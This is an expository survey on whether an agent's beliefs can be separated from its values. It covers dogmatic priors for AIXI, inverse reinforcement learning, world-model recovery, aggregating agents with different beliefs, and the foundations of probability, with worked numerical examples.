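*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that beliefs can also account for an agent's behaviour. The paper studies AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected future reward. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

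Leike and Hutter start with any policy a computer could follow, any universal prior and any positive number ε. They prove that there is a second universal prior, the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI keeps following the policy as long as the policy's value under the original prior stays above ε. The theorem assumes finitely many possible actions and observations, and that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum.

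The dogmatic prior combines the original prior with an environment that behaves as the original prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives it a reward of 0 forever. The weights of this punishing environment and the original prior are in the ratio 1 to ε.

Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever. The original prior predicts an average reward of 0.2 from the left lever and 0.9 from the right. We want the agent to always pull the left lever, and we set ε to 0.1.

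| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of always pulling left | Value of pulling right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 0.091 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Punishing environment | 0.909 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.2 | 0.082 |

The agent pulls the left lever. Both hypotheses predict the same results from this, so their weights stay the same however long it continues. A single reward from the right lever would rule out the punishing environment, but the agent never tries it. Leike and Hutter note that making the agent explore more can alleviate the problem. The agent would also switch levers if it expected only 0.05 from the left one, since it would then have little to lose.

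The dogmatic prior is more surprising than the watchman's utility function because the rewards stay the same and the agent doesn't rule out any computable environment in advance. It also differs from state-by-state rescaling, which has to change both probabilities and utilities. Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior under which every policy is optimal for agents that care about only a fixed number of steps. In effect, the agent believes that a random code scrambles its actions before they reach the world, so its choice of actions makes no difference.

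### Inferring goals when we know the beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It usually assumes that the agent acts optimally and that we know how its actions affect the world. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all of them in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

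Suppose a robot goes to the workshop and stays there, although it could go to the storeroom. If rewards depend only on which room it is in, its behaviour is optimal whenever the workshop's reward is at least as high as the storeroom's. Rewards of 5 for the workshop and 0 for the storeroom fit this behaviour, and so do 0.001 and 0. Rewards of 0 for both also fit, since every policy is then optimal.

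With more states, we compare their values. A state's value is the total discounted reward the policy would collect from there. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh shows that when rewards depend only on the state, the policy is optimal if each action it takes leads to states with at least as high an average value as any other action would.

We can also picture the set of rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. For each policy, record the share of discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Multiplying each share by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's average reward, just as weighting utilities by probabilities gives an expected utility. The shares that the agent can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function defines a direction in the same space, and the best policies are those furthest in that direction.

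A deterministic policy that is the only optimum for some reward function lies at a corner of this shape. The same corner is furthest in many directions, which form a cone. Multiplying a reward function in the cone by a positive number, or adding two of them, gives another reward function in the cone. A policy in the middle of the shape isn't furthest in any direction, so it is optimal only for reward functions that make all policies equally good. For example, if the cloud-seeding pilot flies only half the time, she must be indifferent to rain.

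Some changes to the rewards never affect which policies are best. For example, we can assign any number, called a potential, to each state. We then add the discounted potential of the new state to each move's reward and subtract the potential of the old state. Over a whole history, these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't control. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) describes all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

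Some changes to a reward function matter only when the best policy isn't available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two reward functions can have the same optimal actions but rank the remaining policies differently. For example, if someone always chooses tea over coffee and water, we don't learn what she would choose if the tea ran out.

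We can learn more by observing the agent in more than one environment, because we can then measure utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Suppose a mouse gives up a crumb to gamble for cheese only when the chance of getting the cheese is at least 0.3. The crumb then has a utility of 0.3 for the mouse, on a scale where getting nothing is 0 and getting the cheese is 1.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh show that an observer who can freely choose the agent's environments needs only a few to determine its reward function, except for the unit and zero point. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that get a bonus for keeping their actions random. Such an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines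 its reward function up to a constant.

Both methods assume that we know what the agent believes about each environment. If the mouse thinks the gamble pays out half as often as it does, its true value for the crumb is 0.15 instead of 0.3. Many results of this kind also assume that the agent discounts future rewards by the same factor at each step, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out.

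### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods also need an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from several people who pursue the same goal imperfectly. For each person, the observer sets a limit on how far that person's average reward could fall short of the best possible. The observer then keeps only the reward functions that are consistent with all the limits.

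Suppose two couriers can each take a north or a south route. The routes' rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale. The first courier always goes north, and we know this is at most 0.2 worse than taking the best route, so the north route's reward must be at least 0.4. The second always goes south, and we know this is at most 0.4 worse than taking the best route, so the north route's reward is at most 0.7. The two bounds together put the north route's reward between 0.4 and 0.7.

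The imperfect couriers only limit how much better one route can be than the other. A courier who always chose the better route would show us which one that is, but not how much better it is. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it, provided we keep the earlier limits. Kim and colleagues also prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can sometimes identify the rewards for which the best policy is optimal, if their behaviour is varied enough and the limits are tight enough.

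The set still includes reward functions that explain nothing, such as one that gives every action the same reward, so Kim and colleagues need further assumptions to choose a useful one. We also need information other than behaviour to set the limits on each person's performance. If we set the first courier's limit at 0.8 instead of 0.2, her choices would be consistent with a north reward as low as 0.1.

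### Does simplicity identify the right goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we don't know how rational a person is. They describe her using a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. They assume we know her complete policy and how the world works, and want to recover the planner and the reward function.

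Any reward function can fit, because the planner might ignore it and produce the observed policy anyway. Suppose a chess player who usually plays well loses her queen through carelessness. At least five explanations fit all her moves:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Winning | Tries to get the reward but makes mistakes |
| Losing | Makes the same mistakes while trying to avoid the reward |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward |
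| Making exactly these moves | Always takes the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding exactly these moves | Always takes the lowest immediate reward |

We normally choose the first explanation because it seems simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

The argument starts with any program that produces a planner and a reward that fit the policy. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions can turn the policy into any of the last three explanations in the table. So each of these three is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Reversing both the reward and the way the planner uses it turns the first explanation into the second, and this also adds very little to the program.

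They also argue that the explanation we would accept is much more complex. It has to specify exactly how strong each bias is and explain details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has defined a reasonable explanation precisely enough to measure its length.

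The definition of simplicity can also be challenged, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. This assumption seems fair, but there is no agreed test of which languages are reasonable.

A different reply is that we should look at how the program works as well as what it produces. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces the chess player's moves works by evaluating how likely each position is to lead to a win. The program for "she wants to make exactly these moves" would then contain that evaluation as a step. Simplicity might therefore help us find her goals even though it doesn't favour the right label for them. But this depends on the shortest program containing recognisable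 goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that the shortest program for human behaviour would contain them.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which suggests that they already share assumptions of this kind. Assuming that the chess player usually makes good moves for her goal, for example, would rule out the idea that she wants to lose.

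### Inferring a world model when we know the goals

Given any two of an agent's goals, world model and policy, we can ask how much we can infer about the third.

| Known | To find | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and world model | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goals | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goals | World model | The method of Richens and colleagues |

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve many different goals, we can work out how its environment behaves just by giving it goals and observing its choices.

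The analysis assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can see the current state, can eventually reach any state from any other, and has at least two actions. The probabilities that link actions to results don't change. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that an optimal agent would achieve 80% of the time.

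Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability 0.7, and we want to find out that probability. We ask the robot to make ten attempts and let it choose between two goals: picking up the cup at most r times, or more than r times. Each goal requires a different first move, so we can see which one it chooses. The robot has to make the same attempts either way, so it should choose the goal it is more likely to achieve.

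| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

An optimal robot switches when r reaches 7, so we can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 70, and we could narrow the range to between 0.69 and 0.70. If we repeat this for every action and result, we can reconstruct the whole environment.

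A less reliable robot gives us less information. With δ = 0.5, it only has to avoid a goal whose chance of success is less than half that of the alternative. It could therefore choose either goal when r is 6 or 7, and we could only conclude that the switch should come somewhere around there. In general, if the true probability is P, the error in our estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

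For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If δ is 0.9, the agent may do only a tenth as well as possible, and the limit on the error rises to 0.20. Increasing n to 10,001 lowers it to 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it meets this standard for long enough goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the limit for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.005, five times the probability we want to measure.

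The method fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. To open a door in one move, an agent needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for every such goal puts no useful limits on the individual probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience, repeating the training ten times. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it.

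Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that agents can't fully observe. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers agents that are better at some goals than others. It constructs sets of goals that each depend on a single transition probability, so competence at one set supports a conclusion only about that part of the agent's world model.

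Savage's theorem recovers subjective beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual dynamics because they assume that the agent is competent. An agent with the dogmatic prior would not meet this assumption, because it keeps pulling the left lever even when we ask for something that only the right lever can provide. The same method recovers subjective beliefs if we assume instead that the agent's choices are nearly optimal given its own beliefs.

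The method also depends on the agent pursuing the goals we give it. We could instead say that the robot's only goal is to respond to each instruction with exactly the moves it makes. Its responses would still carry information about the gripper, but that description gives us no reason to treat them as the robot's beliefs.

### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

Even if we know an agent's goal and have seen it choose well, we may not be able to predict what it will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system maximises a known utility according to its world model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of the system's decisions in the original environment.

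In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI chooses B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two world models agree about everything in the original data but disagree about these patients:

| | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
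| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The original data don't settle the matter because only 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with. A helped half of these patients and B helped all of them. Nobody knows how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. A could therefore help from 20% to 80% of all patients on the drug, and B from 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either choice.

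We could predict the AI's choice if the intervention changed less. Suppose 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and among all patients, 20% had it and were helped by A, while 70% had it and would have been helped by B. Even if A helped the remaining 10%, it would help at most 30% of patients on the drug, while B would help at least 70%, so the AI would choose B. Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't rule out any choice if the AI learns that the environment has changed without learning how.

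Uncertainty about the AI's values widens the ranges further. If its real goal could be completely unrelated to patients' health, we learn nothing from its past choices about what it will do for the new patients. If we know that its goal is satisfied in at least 90% of cases where a patient recovers, we learn something, but not enough to predict its choice here.

Some beliefs remain hidden even if we know the AI's values. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well had he belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the AI believes a decision is fair in this sense. Its behaviour is always consistent with that belief, so we can never conclude from its choices alone that it believes the decision is unfair.

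### Watching an agent learn and looking inside it

Watching how an agent learns may not be enough to separate its beliefs from its values. New evidence should change what the agent believes but not what it wants. However, a commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out that any conclusion can fit any evidence if the agent started with a strange enough prior. An agent's values can also affect how it seems to learn.

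McGregor and colleagues give an example in which an agent wants to succeed at least once. On its first move, it has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which happened. In X, it needs action A to succeed again, while in Y it needs action B to succeed for the first time. It should choose B, since a second success is worth nothing to it.

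The agent might correctly believe that X has a probability of 0.9, but an observer who thought it wanted a success on its second move would conclude that it considers Y more likely than X. McGregor and colleagues show that two descriptions fit everything the agent does. Either it updates its beliefs as if it hadn't succeeded yet, or it updates them by Bayes' rule and doesn't care about further successes.

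Looking inside an agent provides evidence that isn't available from its behaviour. Two chess programs might make the same move in every position, even though one looks it up in a table and the other searches ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't cover this evidence, because it concerns only the policy.

Researchers can train a second program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from a chess program's internal activity. They can then alter that activity and check whether the chess program moves as if the pieces had changed places. If it does, that is good evidence that it represents the board. Richens and colleagues note that a probe may find knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which their own method could miss. They also warn that the knowledge could be partly in the probe instead of the agent, and that expecting sensible behaviour after altering the agent's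 activity already assumes the agent has a model of cause and effect.

Beliefs can be hard to separate from values even when researchers know how an agent chooses its actions. Suppose they find that a chess program gives each position a score between 0 and 1 and moves towards the highest. A score of 0.7 might be the program's estimate of the probability of winning, or how much it values the position. If a win is worth 1 to the program and any other result is worth 0, the two are the same number.

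## What happens when agents with different beliefs and values are combined?

Two people who must act together can disagree about the facts or about what they want. The same method settles either kind of disagreement when it is the only one, but not when they disagree about both. This suggests that beliefs and values are not fully interchangeable.

Suppose the engineer and a colleague must either both join the start-up or both take the safe job. They agree that success has a probability of 0.1, but it is worth 9 to her and 12 to him. If we give them equal weight, success is worth 10.5 to the pair. Joining has an expected utility of 1.05, against 1 for the job, so they join. Now suppose they both value success at 9, but she gives it a probability of 0.1 and he gives it 0.14. The average probability is 0.12, so joining has an expected utility of 1.08 and they join again. In both cases, the pair's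 expected utility is the average of the two members' expected utilities, because expected utility is linear in probabilities and in utilities.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's members share the same beliefs, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. As Broome presents the theorem, it assumes that each member's preferences fit expected utility theory, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group obeys the Pareto principle. Under this principle, the group is indifferent between two options if every member is, and it prefers A to B if some members prefer A and none prefer B. The theorem does not determine the weights.

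### When beliefs and values both differ

Suppose the colleague gives success a probability of 0.02 but values it at 45. Joining is worth 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 to him and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to the engineer, so both prefer the job. If we average their probabilities and utilities separately, the pair gives success a probability of 0.06 and a utility of 27. Joining is then worth 0.06 × 27 = 1.62, so the pair joins even though each of them prefers the job.

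No other way of choosing the pair's probabilities and utilities solves the problem in general. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) asks when a group whose members all satisfy Savage's axioms can satisfy them too. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, weak versions of the Pareto principle force the group to adopt a single member's preferences, and the strong version leaves no solution. Exceptions are possible when the members are less diverse, as in the two cases above.

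The pair could average their expected utilities directly, which always satisfies the Pareto principle. This gives 0.9 for joining and 1 for the job, so they take the job. But this rule gives the engineer's tastes five times as much weight as her colleague's if the start-up would succeed (0.1 against 0.02), and slightly less weight than his if it would fail (0.9 against 0.98). If she prefers tea as strongly as he prefers coffee, the pair would buy tea in the first state and coffee in the second. This violates Savage's axioms, which require an agent to rank prizes the same way in every state.

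Mongin relaxes that requirement in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory*. State-dependent utilities allow us to describe the pair as a single expected-utility maximiser, but we can then give the pair almost any probabilities and adjust its utilities to match, as we did for the optimist.

Another response is to apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes. The group then forms its own probabilities and consults its members only about what they want. Broome explains that this "ex post" approach is appealing because democratic principles may require a society to respect people's wants, but it is less clear that they require it to respect people's beliefs. The approach would let the pair join the start-up, since their agreement on the job rests on incompatible beliefs. But it needs outcomes whose value doesn't depend on beliefs, and Jeffrey's theory has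 none, though Broome thinks complete possible worlds might qualify. The approach therefore assumes that we can separate beliefs from values before we combine people.

### How predictions change the weights

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) keeps the Pareto principle and asks what a shared agent must do as it learns. The agent serves "players", such as companies or nations that might share an AI system. Before it starts, the players choose a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better by one player's own expectations without being worse by another's.

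If the agent can randomise between policies, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Suppose their weights are w₁ and w₂, and the agent will observe something, o, before it acts. Each person's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by the probabilities that person gives them. The part of the sum that concerns what the agent does after observing o is therefore

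w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ given o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ given o)

The agent uses each person's beliefs to judge how well an act serves that person. After each observation, it also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observation. If the weights start equal, and one person gave the observation a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the new weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. If the two share beliefs, the ratio between their weights never changes and we get Harsanyi's weighted sum.

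Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but suppose Alice gives red a probability of 0.8 and green 0.2, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. (Critch and Russell use 0.9 and 0.1.) With equal starting weights, the robot compares these totals:

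| Robot's choice | Total if the cake is red | Total if the cake is green |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 24 | 6 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 6 | 24 |

The robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. In advance, each expects 0.8 × 30 = 24 from this policy, compared with 20 from always sharing. In effect, they have bet on the colour. No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both. If they disagreed less, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the bet would be worth only 18 to each and the robot would share the cake.

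Because Alice predicted the colour better, the agent now gives her wants more weight. If a second observation, on which they disagree just as much, also matches her prediction, her weight rises to 0.94. Bob's weight falls to 0.06 because he predicted badly, not because anyone found fault with his values. Critch notes that the weights change as if the agent were using Bayes' rule to learn which of two packages is correct, one containing Alice's beliefs and utilities and the other Bob's. The packages are a mathematical fiction that links what is true to what ought to be done. Critch suggests that a person who combined several outlooks in this way might experience the change in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

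We can remove the shifting weights by redescribing Alice and Bob. Suppose both think red and green equally likely, but Alice values red cake at 1.6 times the original amounts and green cake at 0.4 times, while Bob does the opposite. A whole red cake is then worth 48 to Alice, so its expected value is 0.5 × 48 = 24, as before. Every total in the table stays the same, and the weights are now fixed and equal. Rescaling the values state by state has turned a disagreement about facts into a disagreement about values, so Harsanyi's formula now applies. The duality lets us handle the two kinds of disagreement alike here, but only by describing Alice and Bob as caring about a colour that doesn't interest them.

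Critch's rule also has practical limits. It assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob learns that Alice has seen the baker's order, he should change his mind instead of betting against her. He also has a reason to abandon the agreement once the red cake arrives. The rule doesn't determine the starting weights, since even a policy that ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal. People might also gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities.

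### Adding the vectors

Demski has suggested a simpler way to combine agents, although he says he hasn't worked it out in detail. He proposes averaging the arrows that represent a proposition for each agent, with P as the horizontal length and Q as the vertical. The group's desirability for a proposition A is then

V(A) = [w₁ × Q₁(A) + w₂ × Q₂(A)] / [w₁ × P₁(A) + w₂ × P₂(A)]

This works for the cake if Alice and Bob both consider the robot's three choices equally likely, whatever the colour. Alice then gives the proposition "the cake is red and Alice gets all of it" a probability of 0.8/3, and Bob gives it 0.2/3. The group's desirability for it is (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 24. The other two choices get 20 and 6, as they do under Critch's rule.

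The suggestion fails if the two people disagree about what the robot will do. Suppose the robot can bake a chocolate cake, a lemon cake or nothing, and we set each person's average desirability to 0.

| Robot's act | Alice's P | Alice's V | Bob's P | Bob's V | Group's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Lemon | 0.4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | −6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −3.4 |

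Alice and Bob both prefer chocolate, but the group prefers lemon. Alice's utilities are larger than Bob's, and she thinks lemon is the more likely cake, so her utility gets most of the weight in the average for lemon, while Bob's gets most of the weight in the average for chocolate. We can fix this by requiring everyone to assign the same probabilities to the robot's acts. The method then agrees with Critch's rule, which never uses the probability of the act being considered.

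Even with this repair, the sum can't give a satisfactory ranking of every proposition. Broome proves that if a group's preferences satisfy Jeffrey's theory and the Pareto principle, its Q must be a weighted sum of the members' Qs, as Demski suggests. The proof sets the tautology's desirability at 0 for everyone and assumes that the members' preferences are not too closely tied together. But the members must also agree on the probability of any proposition that they all find neutral, meaning as desirable as the tautology. If Alice and Bob each expect to do equally well whether the cake is red or green, its colour is neutral for both. Since they disagree about how likely the cake is to be red, no group ranking can meet Broome's conditions.

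The sum also depends on how we describe each person. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that four cases are equally likely, but have different utilities for them. We can apply a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation to each person's description, making Alice's more optimistic and Bob's more pessimistic. In the earlier notation, c is 0.5 for Alice and −0.5 for Bob, and each person's Q stays the same. We then average their vectors with equal weights.

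| Case | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Group's Q | Group's P before rotations | Group's P after rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Before the rotations, the group is indifferent between "case 1 or 2" and "case 1 or 4", since both have a desirability of −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. Afterwards, their desirabilities are −0.67 and −0.4, so the group prefers "case 1 or 4", even though the members' preferences haven't changed.

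After the rotations, the group is one that Broome constructs as a counterexample to Harsanyi's theorem within Jeffrey's theory. It satisfies the Pareto principle, yet no permitted rescaling makes its utility the sum of the members' utilities. A rotation can therefore affect the result of combining agents, even though it doesn't change what any one agent chooses. To use Demski's method, we need to know which probabilities represent each member's beliefs, and we can't determine these from preferences alone.

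### Pooling when log-probability is utility

We could avoid combining beliefs and values separately by representing each agent with a single distribution. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, uses this approach to study whether a neural network could be made up of smaller agents. Each agent i has a distribution Pᵢ that gives every outcome in a finite set a positive probability, and its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o).

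There are two standard ways to pool such distributions, using weights βᵢ that sum to 1. The linear pool is their weighted average:

P(x) = Σ βᵢ × Pᵢ(x)

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together, with the weights as powers, and divides by a total Z so that the results sum to 1:

P(x) = Π Pᵢ(x)^βᵢ / Z

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, so logarithmic pooling applies Harsanyi's formula and then converts the result back into probabilities.

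An agent benefits from pooling if its expected utility is higher when outcomes come from the pool than when they come from its own distribution. The difference is its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = Σ P(x) × ln Pᵢ(x) − Σ Pᵢ(x) × ln Pᵢ(x)

Suppose two friends are choosing dinner. Both give pizza a probability of 0.9. One gives curry 0.08 and sushi 0.02, and the other gives curry 0.02 and sushi 0.08. With equal weights, the results are:

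| Distribution of dinners | Pizza | Curry | Sushi | Expected utility for each friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's own | 0.9 | 0.08 or 0.02 | 0.02 or 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |

Both friends lose from the linear pool and gain from the logarithmic one, which makes their shared favourite more likely.

Linear pooling can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. A linear pool has at least as much entropy as its members have on average, and with logarithmic utilities any extra entropy cancels any gain. The paper compares linear pooling to letting one randomly chosen member decide for everyone, which can be very bad for the others.

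Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member if there are at least three outcomes. With only two, it can't benefit one of two differing agents without harming the other. For example, if two agents give an outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the equal-weight pool gives it 0.71. Both agents count the more probable outcome as better, so the first gains 0.045 in expected utility and the second loses 0.125. Even with three outcomes, no positive weights benefit every member of some groups. A benefit to one agent also doesn't always extend to the smaller agents that make it up.

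These theorems are about what an agent wants only if its log-probabilities measure desire. The logarithmic score normally measures predictive success, so a forecaster scores higher when she gave a higher probability to what happened. Suppose we replace pizza with a crop failure that two farmers both expect with probability 0.9. The logarithmic pool raises this probability to 0.918 and the farmers' "welfare" increases, although both dread the failure.

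Lee, Kondor and Ngo justify their choice by noting that developers train language models to give high log-probability to their training text. But this training fits the model to existing text and doesn't reward it for making probable text occur. It is therefore a reason to treat the distribution as a forecast, but not yet as a goal.

The paper's general definitions allow an agent's utility to be separate from its probabilities, and the impossibility result for two outcomes then no longer holds. If the agent who gave the outcome 0.6 wants it to happen, and the agent who gave it 0.8 doesn't, both prefer the pooled probability of 0.71 to their own. But if these probabilities are only beliefs, pooling them makes both agents more hopeful without changing what will happen.

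If we instead read the friends' distributions as targets, they do represent goals, but each friend would then do best by choosing pizza every night, for a utility of −0.105, just as the chess player did best by winning every game. The logarithmic pool's utility of −0.360 is an improvement only for someone who would otherwise match her target.

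## Is belief or value more fundamental?

Neither belief nor value is more fundamental in an agent's behaviour, because its choices reflect both. Internally, some agents may store beliefs separately from desires, while others may mix the two. Beliefs have a clearer standard of correctness than desires, since a belief is wrong when it doesn't match the facts, but some desires have a standard too.

### Deriving belief from choice

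Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to measure both beliefs and desires from choices. He began with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. If the engineer prefers success to failure, but is indifferent between "success if heads, failure if tails" and the reverse, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure utility, because anything she values the same as a coin flip between two prizes has a utility halfway between theirs. Once we know her utilities, we can work out her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between a sure prize worth 0.9 and a start-up worth 9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, her probability of success is 0.9/9 = 0.1.

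De Finetti and Savage also derived probabilities from choices. This approach is attractive because beliefs guide action. If a supposed belief could never affect any choice, it would be hard to say what holding it would mean.

Nesov takes the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation to show that probability is an aspect of preference. In his view, an agent's probabilities and utilities are both just data that determine how it ranks its options, and neither is more objective than the other. But he limits this claim to agents whose way of deciding is already given. Someone who has only a world to live in and a vague idea of how to act must still work out what is likely, and Nesov grants that probability would then be much more distinct from preference.

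Wei Dai has asked whether probabilities might measure how much an agent cares about each possible world. On this reading, the worlds where the start-up succeeds and those where it fails are equally real, and the engineer's 0.1 and 0.9 are the weights she gives to what happens in them. When the investor commits, she ignores the worlds where he doesn't, since her choice no longer affects them, and rescales the other weights. This would explain why probabilities and utilities can trade off state by state, since both would measure concern.

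The difficulty is that no probability would then be mistaken. Someone who spends her savings on lottery tickets could say that she cares mainly about the worlds where she wins. We could reply that most people care more about worlds where familiar regularities continue, but this only describes their concern without explaining why past evidence should shape it.

Deriving beliefs from choices also seems to get the explanation backwards. The engineer turns down the start-up because she thinks it will probably fail. If the investor commits, she may change her mind about joining, buying shares and moving house, and one change of belief explains all three. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce calls it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire. He therefore doesn't object when Allan Gibbard adds two conditions on beliefs to Savage's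 theorem. The agent must be certain what each act would lead to in each state, in every respect she cares about, and certain that her acts don't influence the states. But Joyce thinks it unwise to build causal decision theory on Savage's theorem, partly because the theorem relies on acts that have the same outcome in every state.

### Justifying probability without desire

The physicist Edwin Jaynes justified the laws of probability by consistency, building on a theorem that Richard Cox proved in 1946. Suppose a robot represents the plausibility of each proposition, given what it knows, by a single number. The plausibility of "A and B" should depend only on how plausible B is and how plausible A is given B. Call the rule for combining these numbers F. The robot can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" in two ways, and consistency requires both to give the same answer:

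F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is continuous and increases with each of its inputs, we can rescale the plausibilities so that F is multiplication, as in the laws of probability. A similar argument about negation shows that the probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1, and neither argument relies on bets or prizes.

Cox's theorem needs a rich enough set of propositions. In 1999, Joseph Halpern constructed a finite example where the plausibilities satisfy conditions like Cox's but can't be rescaled into probabilities. Even when the theorem applies, consistency permits many different beliefs. The engineer's 0.1 and the optimist's 0.9 both obey the laws of probability, so Jaynes needed further principles for choosing a starting probability.

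In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce considers de Finetti's argument from guaranteed betting losses too practical to show that anything is wrong with a person's beliefs as beliefs. He instead judges beliefs by their accuracy, or how close they are to the truth.

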